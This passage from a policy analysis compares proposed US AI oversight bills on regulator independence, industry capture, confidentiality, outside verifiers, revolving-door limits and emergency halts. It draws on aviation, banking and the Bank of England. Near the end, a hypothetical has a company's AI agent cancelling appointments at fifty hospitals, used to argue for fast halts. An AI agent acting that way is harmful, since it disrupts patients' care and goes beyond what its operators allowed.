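| Who appoints or takes charge | Commerce Secretary appoints the director | An Under Secretary of Commerce (July version) | A new Commerce regulator | The testing centre, with the Commerce Secretary deciding on releases |
| Who pays | Congress, up to $20 million a year | Congress would still have to fund the office (July version) | – | – |
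| Who may take part | Developers that volunteer; outsiders whom the director consults | Licensed outside verifiers; state attorneys general who opt in (July version) | Outside verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What it can block | Nothing | Dangerous models | Any advanced model until it has approval | Dangerous models, and capability growth beyond set limits |
| Who reviews the body | Two congressional committees, through a yearly report | Courts, by default | Courts, by default | Courts, by default |

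"By default" refers to general administrative law, which lets a company challenge a binding decision unless Congress provides otherwise.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would protect the testing centre less than its supporters might expect. The bill sets no term for the director and no limit on dismissal. It requires the centre both to measure risks and to support continued American leadership in AI, a mix of duties like the one Congress ended at the FAA in 1996. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, and the arrangement would expire after five years.

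Some provisions would help protect the centre. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which would make it harder for a department to suppress one. Publications would go through NIST's internal scientific review when the director considers it practicable. Congress would also see the centre's budget and goals each year.

Funding for the center is unsettled. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but its sponsor, Obernolte, called $20 million a year insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts.

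Under the bill's confidentiality clause, the centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the related activity. If Larkfield told the centre about the stray password and California's attorney general later investigated the same incident, Larkfield could argue that the state cannot use those facts. A court might reject that argument if the state had learned the facts independently, but the clause's wording leaves room for it.

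Aviation's reporting system is a better model. Since 1976, pilots and others have sent NASA more than two million confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The FAA generally does not use a report to punish the person who sent it, but this protection excludes accidents and crimes. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports, so regulators can learn from them and change the rules. The House bill would protect the company but restrict how everyone else may use what they learn.

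The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three regulatory bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version had the Under Secretary license and oversee outside verifiers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the law. This is a useful safeguard because states that opted in could still act against a company that had won over the federal office.

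A critique of that version, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicted that the office would be unprepared and underpowered. It also noted that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. Developers learn to get more from less computation, as DeepSeek's R1 showed, so a threshold that can only rise would tend to miss capable models.

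MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would improve on informal approval if it made officials publish criteria and explain refusals. Without those duties, licensing would give officials considerable power to trade approval with a favoured company or withhold it from a critic.

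MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on outside verifiers, so the Gujarat experiment is directly relevant to both. Who selects and pays the verifiers may matter more than how the statute defines their independence. The White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the developers choose their own auditors, this will repeat the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

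The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models both before internal use and before release. This is nearly the reverse of the FAA's arrangement, in which company employees acted for the government. Evaluators paid by the government would have less to fear from Larkfield's managers, but they would share an office with its engineers every day, and Braithwaite and Grabosky's findings suggest that sending the same people each time encourages closeness. Rotating the evaluators would help, though new ones would know less about the company's systems.

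The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would be a safeguard against a weak regulator, because a hospital harmed by a model could sue even if the regulator did nothing. The testing centre could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds.

Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest problem because most measures would take effect only after 18 months. By METR's estimate, that is long enough for AI time horizons to double five times. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halts, and so could hold the draft's strongest power before most of the rules around it applied. The sponsors promise due process and, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan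 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would reserve halts for "serious and immediate danger". Those protections should take effect on the same day as the power to issue halts.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Banking offers some evidence on what a second regulator adds. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks under the same rules, and Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. The state supervisors' leniency was associated with more bank failures. Local economic conditions and differences in resources seemed to contribute to the leniency, but the researchers found no sign that supervisors' moves to industry jobs explained it. A state that hosts large AI developers might be lenient for similar reasons, although California has so far legislated earlier than Congress.

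### Where safeguards conflict

Protecting an agency from ministers also protects it from voters. If a director with a seven-year term decided that discrimination by AI did not matter, a newly elected government that had promised to tackle it would have to wait for the term to end or change the law.

British monetary policy has a workable compromise. The Bank of England sets interest rates independently, but under a 1998 Act the Treasury can overrule it in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury must put its order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. An AI statute could similarly let a minister withhold test results, such as the Larkfield report, but only by signing a dated order with reasons and sending it to a parliamentary committee, in confidence if necessary. This would keep the decision with someone voters can remove and, unlike an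 informal instruction, leave a written record.

Limits on taking industry jobs after leaving a regulator make it harder to recruit experts. Suppose an agency pays an engineer £150,000 a year and she could later earn £600,000 a year at a developer. A two-year ban on such jobs, during which she earns £150,000 a year elsewhere, would cost her £900,000. If she stayed at the agency for five years, it would have to pay her another £180,000 a year to compensate her, more than doubling her salary. Few governments would do that, so many good engineers would never apply.

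A narrower limit on taking industry jobs has fewer drawbacks. After a senior examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank, Congress barred senior bank examiners for one year from joining a bank they had recently supervised. They can still work for any other bank. The equivalent rule for AI would be stricter in practice, because there are only a few leading developers and a tester may have tested models from all of them. An agency could reduce this problem by assigning each tester to one or two companies. It could also keep anyone who is negotiating for a job with a developer away from that developer's models.

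Court review can also be too slow when a model is doing harm. If Larkfield's agent were cancelling appointments at fifty hospitals, nobody would want to wait for a hearing before stopping it. But if no hearing ever followed, a minister could use the same power to ruin a company that had criticised the government. The agency should therefore be able to act first, but have to give written reasons within a day or two, and the halt should expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. An expiry date suits this power because inaction would end the emergency order while leaving the agency in place.
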